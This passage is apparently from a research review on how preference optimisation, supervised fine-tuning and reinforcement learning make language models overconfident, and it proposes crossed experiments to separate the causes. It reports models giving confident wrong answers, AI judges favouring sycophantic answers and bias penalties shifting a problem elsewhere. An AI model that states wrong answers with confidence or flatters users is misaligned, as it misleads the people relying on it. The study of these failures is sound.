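Preference optimisation can widen the gap in probability between two answers whether the preferred one was more assertive, more accurate or picked at random. For one pair of answers, the DPO loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, β is a fixed weight and σ is the logistic function. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so if a pair always carries the same label, further training keeps widening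 the gap. Even if the model lacks the knowledge to judge either answer, training can lower the loss by concentrating probability on the preferred one, and the model may then concentrate probability on one answer to new questions too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a related account, "preference collapse", in which optimising for preferred answers makes a model neglect alternatives that could be correct.

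The proof in Huang and colleagues concerns the pressure on the training pairs, and only an experiment can show whether it carries over to new questions. They tested this by capping the gap while keeping the pairs and labels the same. After eight passes through the data, Mistral made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the capped version. Since the labels were identical, the loss itself must have contributed to the difference. After a single pass, the cap had prevented only 39 errors, so the effect seems to build up with repeated training on the same pairs.

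### What comparisons between checkpoints leave open

Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage a change appeared without showing what caused it. The training text, answer style and prompt format all changed between Tülu 3's base and SFT checkpoints. Each later stage also inherited the effects of earlier stages. Reinforcement learning added 231 confident errors, but it might have added fewer or more if DPO had not come first.

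Whether the base model or the assistant is better calibrated can depend on the test. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared base and assistant versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro and found the assistants better calibrated on all three measures: token probabilities, stated confidence, and the doubt in their wording as rated by another model. This is a clear exception to the evidence that base models are better calibrated, which *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes as consistent. On factual questions, Huang and colleagues found the assistant version of Qwen3-8B worse calibrated than the base version, with ECE rising from 0.042 to 0.400.

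The tests differ in ways that could explain this. Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning and a confidence score in a set format, and averaged token probabilities over the whole response instead of a short answer. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, reasoning worsened the calibration of base models. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses that broke the format, and base models probably broke it more often. Their test may have disadvantaged base models, and a prompt for short factual answers may favour them.

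Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, removed some of these differences by training three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They trained one by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, another by reinforcement learning with a reward based only on correctness, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

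The researchers measured how useful each model's internal confidence was before and after it reasoned. Before reasoning, they measured how often confidence was higher for a problem the model could solve than for one it could not, where 0.5 is chance. After reasoning, they took a majority vote over many sampled solutions, then repeated the vote with only the most confident tenth.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Solvable ranked above unsolvable, before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident tenth voting |
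|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about the problems it could not solve, which fits the harm seen in Tülu 3. But after reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the three for choosing among solutions, which doesn't fit a steady decline from one training stage to the next. All the copies started from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment cannot show when overconfidence first appeared.

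Li and colleagues also measured how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, not whether that confidence is too high. A model that gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.96 to its wrong ones ranks them perfectly, but Huang and colleagues would count all its errors as confident.

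## Experiments that could separate the causes

Comparing checkpoints shows when confident errors appear. To find out why they appear, researchers would have to retrain the model with one suspected cause removed and everything else unchanged. The explanations predict different outcomes because each cause affects a different sense of overconfidence. The inheritance account has two rows in the table below because rare facts and plain writing are separate features of the pretraining text.

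| Cause removed | Abstention | Tone | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' dislike of hedges | Little change, unless the new labels also stop punishing refusals | More hedges, above all in wrong answers | Stated confidence falls, internal probabilities change little |
| Demonstrations that state facts the model lacks | Rises on unfamiliar questions | Little change, unless the new demonstrations also hedge | Little change, since a blind guess can already be calibrated |
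| Rare facts in pretraining text | Little change | As few hedges as before, but fewer wrong answers | Fewer errors at every level of confidence |
| Plain assertion in pretraining text | Little change | More hedges in the base model | Little change |
| Reward for correct answers only | Rises where the model is unlikely to be right | Little change | Fewer confident errors, but the remaining answers keep extreme probabilities |

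If an abstention earns half a point, answering still scores higher on average than abstaining when the best answer is more likely right than wrong. On those questions, training still pushes the model's probability of giving that answer towards 1. Partial credit should therefore remove confident errors only on questions where the best answer is no more likely to be right than wrong.

An explanation would also lose support if an experiment changed a different behavior from the one it predicts. If new preference labels made a model abstain more often without changing its wording, raters would be affecting its overconfidence, but not through the dislike of hedges that the usual account describes.

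### A crossed experiment on an open pipeline

A crossed experiment trains a model under every combination of the possible causes, so it can show how they depend on each other, which removing them one at a time cannot. Two versions each of the demonstrations, the preference labels and the reward make eight combinations. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 suit this design because their developers published training data and checkpoints. Every run would start from the same base model, such as Olmo 3 7B, and go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order.

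One set of demonstrations would be the originals, and the other would admit ignorance wherever the base model lacks a fact. Becker and colleagues have already built most of the tools, including a test of which claims a base model can recall. They deleted the unknown claims, which shortened the answers. Replacing each unknown claim with a brief admission ("I don't know when it opened") would keep the two sets closer in length.

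The preference labels are harder to arrange, because Olmo 3's own preference stage used no raters. The experimenters would have to use human-judged pairs instead, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used to test AI judges' bias towards assertive answers. Half the cells would keep the human labels. The other half would use the same answers but flip enough labels for hedged answers to win half of their comparisons with equally correct unhedged ones. If hedged answers had won 470 of 1,000 such comparisons, the experimenters would flip 30. Flipping labels also adds noise, so they should flip the same number of randomly chosen labels in the first half, on pairs where neither answer hedges. Both sets of labels would still reflect raters' dislike of refusals, and removing that would require another version of the labels.

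In the last stage, the model would answer factual questions that a program can check. In every cell, a right answer would earn 1 and a wrong one 0, while an abstention would earn either 0 or 0.5. *TruthRL* (2025) tried a more elaborate reward, in which abstaining earns +1 on questions the model seems not to know and any other response to them earns −1, but a simple reward with three levels generally worked better. Fixed rewards for abstaining can also lead a model to drift into abstaining on everything, as *KARL* describes. Every response in a group then earns the same reward, and learning stops.

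The table lists the eight cells. The percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Demonstrations | Preference labels | Reward | Confident errors (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correctness only | 30% |
| Original | Original | Partial credit | 30% |
| Original | Balanced | Correctness only | 28% |
| Original | Balanced | Partial credit | 28% |
| Rewritten | Original | Correctness only | 26% |
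| Rewritten | Original | Partial credit | 14% |
| Rewritten | Balanced | Correctness only | 24% |
| Rewritten | Balanced | Partial credit | 12% |

The main effect of a change is the average of the four cells that include it minus the average of the four that don't. Cells with rewritten demonstrations average 19% and cells with the originals average 29%, so rewriting has a main effect of −10 points. Balanced labels have a main effect of −2 points (23% against 25%), and partial credit has a main effect of −6 points (21% against 27%).

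No cell actually shows a fall of 6 points from partial credit. It achieves nothing with the original demonstrations and removes 12 points with the rewritten ones. The interaction measures this dependence. Write ȳ for the average over the two kinds of label, with a first subscript for demonstrations (1 if rewritten) and a second for reward (1 if partial credit):

interaction = (ȳ₁₁ − ȳ₀₁) − (ȳ₁₀ − ȳ₀₀) = (13 − 29) − (25 − 29) = −12

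Real models could well behave like this, because a reward can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains, and the original demonstrations may never teach it to. The opposite failure has already occurred, and it too depended on the training that came before the reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced KnowRL, a method whose reward gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Every run that skipped the supervised stage collapsed into refusals. A run that included it, with a different learning rate from the released code, ended with a refusal rate of 0.2%.

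The experimenters would also need several runs per cell, because two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they could not measure this variation. Suppose the rate of confident errors has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs of the same cell. With four runs per cell, a main effect compares 16 runs with 16 others, and its standard error is 2 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or 0.7 points. The interaction compares four groups of eight runs, and its standard error is 2 × √(4/8), or 1.4 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect would therefore take four times as many runs. This calculation assumes that all 32 runs start from the base model. If several cells branch from one SFT checkpoint, they share the random variation from its training, and the real uncertainty is larger.

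### What to measure in each cell

The experimenters would test every model after each stage on three kinds of question: facts the base model can recall, facts it cannot recall, and questions with no answer. A total abstention rate could mislead because it includes refusals of answerable questions. Becker and colleagues trained a model on rewritten demonstrations and tested it on a set of questions, half of which were unanswerable because they mentioned things that do not exist. The model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, but 37% of its refusals were on questions that had answers.

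To test tone, experimenters would count the wrong answers a model gives without a hedge when it replies in ordinary sentences and the prompt does not ask for confidence. To test probability, they could measure confidence over the meanings of answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, so that sentence length would not affect the result. They should report confident errors as a share of all questions, alongside accuracy, so that a model cannot appear to improve just by answering fewer questions.

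Short questions with known answers make a safer main test than biographies. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of claims counted as supported fell by about 20 points for methods that produced long biographies, a larger change than any training method produced. One model in their study had the highest supported share because it wrote only one sentence about each person, with fewer than one checkable claim on average.

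### Why pretraining needs its own experiment

Adding pretraining to the design would double the number of cells and require a second run over trillions of tokens. Changing only one thing in web text would also be difficult, because facts that appear once tend to concern obscure people, and the sources that mention them may differ in tone from an encyclopedia or a newspaper. Small models trained on invented biographies, like those Zucchet and colleagues used, avoid both problems.

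An experiment could vary how often facts appear in a corpus and how the corpus hedges them. Two corpora could contain the same number of biographies, but statements about people who appear only once would make up 20% of one and 50% of the other. Each would have three versions, for six corpora in total: one with no hedges, one with hedges on half of the statements about people who appear once, and one with the same number of hedges placed at random. The random version is a control, since a model could learn to hedge often without learning when to.

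The experimenters would then ask each model about people in its corpus and people it had never seen. If the statistical account is right, the share of people mentioned only once in the corpus should affect how often the models are wrong, whatever the style of the text. If style matters as well, models should hedge more about unfamiliar people only when hedges in the corpus marked the people who appeared once.

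Giving all six models the same supervised fine-tuning would show whether the differences between them persist. If models pretrained on the hedged and unhedged corpora then sounded equally sure, the style of pretraining text would be a poor explanation for an assistant's tone. Experiments on small models could show the direction of such effects, but not how much of a commercial assistant's overconfidence comes from pretraining.

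### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose that unhedged demonstrations and raters' dislike of hedges can each teach a model to leave out hedges, and that either alone can produce the full effect. The rates of confident errors in this example are invented.

| | Raters neutral | Raters dislike hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations hedge where needed | 2% | 10% |
| Demonstrations always plain | 10% | 10% |

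An ordinary pipeline has both causes, and its rate of confident errors stays at 10% if a developer only replaces the raters or only rewrites the demonstrations. Researchers who removed one cause in each of two careful studies would therefore conclude that neither matters. A researcher who instead adds one cause to a clean pipeline sees the rate rise from 2% to 10% and may conclude that this cause explains the whole problem.

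In the crossed experiment, each cause has a main effect of 4 points, the average of 0 and 8, and the interaction is −8. The 0 is what a developer would gain by fixing one cause alone in the present pipeline, while the 8 shows that either cause can produce the problem by itself. The 4 is an average over two pipelines, one of which may not matter to the developer. A claim that raters account for some percentage of overconfidence is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the rest of the pipeline.

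Real data show a similar overlap. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) varied both the demonstrations and the preference pairs for Llama 2 70B. They used the base model's own answers as demonstrations for factual prompts, and added preference pairs in which retrieved documents supported a larger share of the preferred answer's claims. The table gives average results for biographies of 183 people.

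| Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Right claims | Wrong claims | Average share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Standard | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Human | With factual pairs | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |
| Partly the model's own | Standard | 24.0 | 28.7 | 46.3% |
| Partly the model's own | With factual pairs | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Changing the demonstrations alone removed 6.3 wrong claims per biography, and changing the pairs alone removed 4.7. Changing both removed 6.5, far less than the 11.0 that the separate effects add up to. Someone who tested the factual pairs only on the model with improved demonstrations would have seen wrong claims fall by 0.2 and might have concluded that the pairs were useless.

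The overlap is much smaller in the share of claims that are correct. Separately, the two changes raised it by 4.0 and 2.6 points, a total of 6.6, and together they raised it by 5.6. On a set of fact-seeking instructions, the combined gain was 7.1 points, more than the 5.7-point sum of the separate gains. So whether the two changes overlap or reinforce each other depends on the test and the measure. Lin and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

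*FLAME* comes closest to the crossed experiment, but it does not test human raters, because the supervised model itself judged which answers followed instructions better and an automatic fact-checker chose the factual pairs. The study also did not measure hedges or probabilities. It is unclear whether the method helps newer models. Amatya and colleagues reproduced a high factuality score for it on Llama 2 70B, but when they applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 33.8% of biography claims were supported, compared with 35.1% without it. That model had already been trained as an assistant and declined 81% of difficult factual questions, so new demonstrations may have had little to correct. Nobody appears to have crossed human preference labels with either demonstrations or rewards.

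### Confounds that would remain

A crossed experiment varies datasets, but one attitude can shape several of them. The people who write demonstrations and those who rate answers may both believe that a good answer gets to the point. Balancing the labels removes that belief's influence from the ratings but not from the demonstrations, so a small effect of the labels would not rule out human taste as a cause. The experimenters could check for a shared preference by asking the writers to rate pairs of hedged and plain answers. If the writers who prefer the plain versions also use fewer hedges in their demonstrations, the two datasets are not separate causes.

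Preference pairs can also introduce the mismatch in knowledge that the imitation account attributes to demonstrations. In a pilot study that did not involve raters' taste, Lin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over its own. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but only 23.5% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were correct. The share was 41.6% when both answers in each pair came from the model itself and a fact-checker chose the better one. Using the same answers in every cell keeps this effect out of the comparison between labels, but the mismatch could still raise the number of errors throughout the experiment.

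Reward models start as copies of language models, whose biases are another influence on their scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models differed in the same way. Narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and in a further test with Qwen, the gap remained even after that many.

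Christian and colleagues did not test confident wording. If a bias toward it carries over in the same way, a reward model trained on perfectly balanced labels could still favour assertive answers. The experiment would then find no effect of the labels, even though the preference stage was making the assistant more assertive. Researchers could detect this by comparing how reward models from two model families score hedged and plain versions of the same answers. DPO has no separate reward model, but it starts from the SFT model and could keep that model's tendencies for similar reasons.

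Later training may also hide the effects of earlier training, so the experimenters need to measure after each stage as well as at the end. Sometimes a later stage changes very little. Amatya and colleagues compared methods on a common benchmark and found that the stage after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points with any method. They suggest that SFT had already fixed the format and length of the answers. If balanced labels had no effect, the preference stage may therefore have been too weak to change anything. An extra run with labels that strongly favour hedges would test this. If even those labels added no hedges, the experiment could not have detected a rater preference.

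### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Balancing the labels might also make a different bias worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this with a penalty on long answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against a reward model that produced a score r, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens n:

adjusted reward = r − λ × n / 100

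They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Right answers ranked above wrong ones by confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on open questions and more confident. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

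Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a penalty on length discourages hedging. This is plausible, since a five-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.4 points at λ = 8, although they measured stated confidence rather than hedges. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so optimising a preference-based reward was not enough to make this model more overconfident. But the model was already an assistant, and earlier training could have raised its confidence.

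In the crossed experiment, a reward that no longer favours plain answers over hedged ones could favour another feature that often accompanies confidence, such as exact figures or citations. Checking the labels or the reward model would not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the result also depends on the starting model. Training on the rewritten demonstrations would produce a different starting model, so the same balanced labels might reduce overconfidence in some cells and shift it elsewhere in others.

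The experimenters therefore need to examine each trained model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). They surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference biases and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been eliminated rather than shifted elsewhere.

### Cheaper tests

A research group without the resources for 32 training runs could still test parts of each explanation. For example, it could have people and AI judges label the same answer pairs, then train one model on each set of labels. The labels would differ on many pairs. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with each other on about 80%.

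AI judges also mark down hedges, so their labels are not a neutral control. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave confident answers to job-interview questions an average score of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. Some of AI judges' biases are stronger than people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI evaluators chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. But people and AI judges can also agree. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges recognised one answer as more qualified and the other as more direct, and five preferred the direct one, as did 13 of 21 AI judges.

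The test therefore needs a third model trained on random labels. If all three models ended up hedging equally little, that would count against the rater account, because the judges' preferences would have made no difference. If only the model trained on random labels kept hedging, a preference for assertive answers would matter, but it would not have to come from people. If all three became equally overconfident in their probabilities, the likely cause would be the DPO loss itself, which can sharpen probabilities whatever the labels are.

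In another test, two groups of raters would compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, half of them wrong, and only one group would be given the correct answers. If the uninformed group preferred unhedged wrong answers and the informed group did not, the uninformed raters were missing errors, and their choices could be explained without a taste for assertive wording. If the informed group still preferred unhedged wrong answers, raters do have that taste. If neither group preferred unhedged answers, the result would count against rater preference as the cause of the assistants' confident tone. The test requires no model training but many judgments. Hedged texts won about 47% of the time in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues studied, and an 80% chance of detecting a bias that small would require roughly 2,200 comparisons per group.

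In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw a simulated outcome of following the assistant's advice before they gave feedback, and fine-tuning on that feedback significantly reduced misleading behaviour. A similar experiment could compare a model trained on informed raters' judgments with one trained on uninformed judgments. If the first made as many confidently worded errors as the second, raters' ignorance of the facts would be a poor explanation for those errors.

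Researchers could also test the imitation account by retraining a model without the demonstrations that a tracing method such as TracVC links to stated confidence. For comparison, they would train another copy after removing the same number of random demonstrations, matched for topic and length. If confidence fell by the same amount in both copies, the flagged examples would have had no special influence. But the demonstrations as a whole could still contribute to overconfidence, because similar examples might remain. Removing 1%, then 10%, then half of the demonstrations, highest scores first, would show whether an effect emerges once those similar examples are gone. Researchers could test pretraining text in the same way with a model small enough to retrain from scratch.

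The remaining test examines the model's internal components. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two small assistants to rate their confidence in answers they had just given. For wrong answers, the researchers ran the same prompt again with the correct answer substituted, and traced much of the difference in confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. When they replaced the outputs of the top ten components in Llama 3.2 3B with fixed averages, calibration error on PopQA fell from 0.570 to 0.018, although a model can also score that low by stating nearly the same confidence every time.

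Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied abstention in ten assistants. They compared the scores of the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention, and searched for components that affected the difference. Typically about 5% of components did. The components that favoured abstaining acted in later layers than those that favoured answering, and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

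Both studies examined finished assistants, so they cannot show which stage of training produced these components. Repeating the measurements on the Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 checkpoints could show this. If the components that raise stated confidence were already as strong in the base model, that would count against the accounts that blame later training. If the components that favour abstaining weakened only during reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness alone, that would support the grading account for abstention and count against imitation as the cause of the weakening.

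Some candidate components will not differ between checkpoints. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that entropy neurons, which help regulate how widely a model spreads its probability, were largely the same in base models and their assistant versions, so they do not explain the difference in confidence. A component can also stay in the same place but receive different inputs. To test for this, researchers could copy a component's outputs from one checkpoint into another while both process the same question. If outputs from the DPO checkpoint made the SFT checkpoint more confident, preference tuning would have changed that component's outputs in a way that raises confidence, but the test would not show whether the labels or the loss caused the change.
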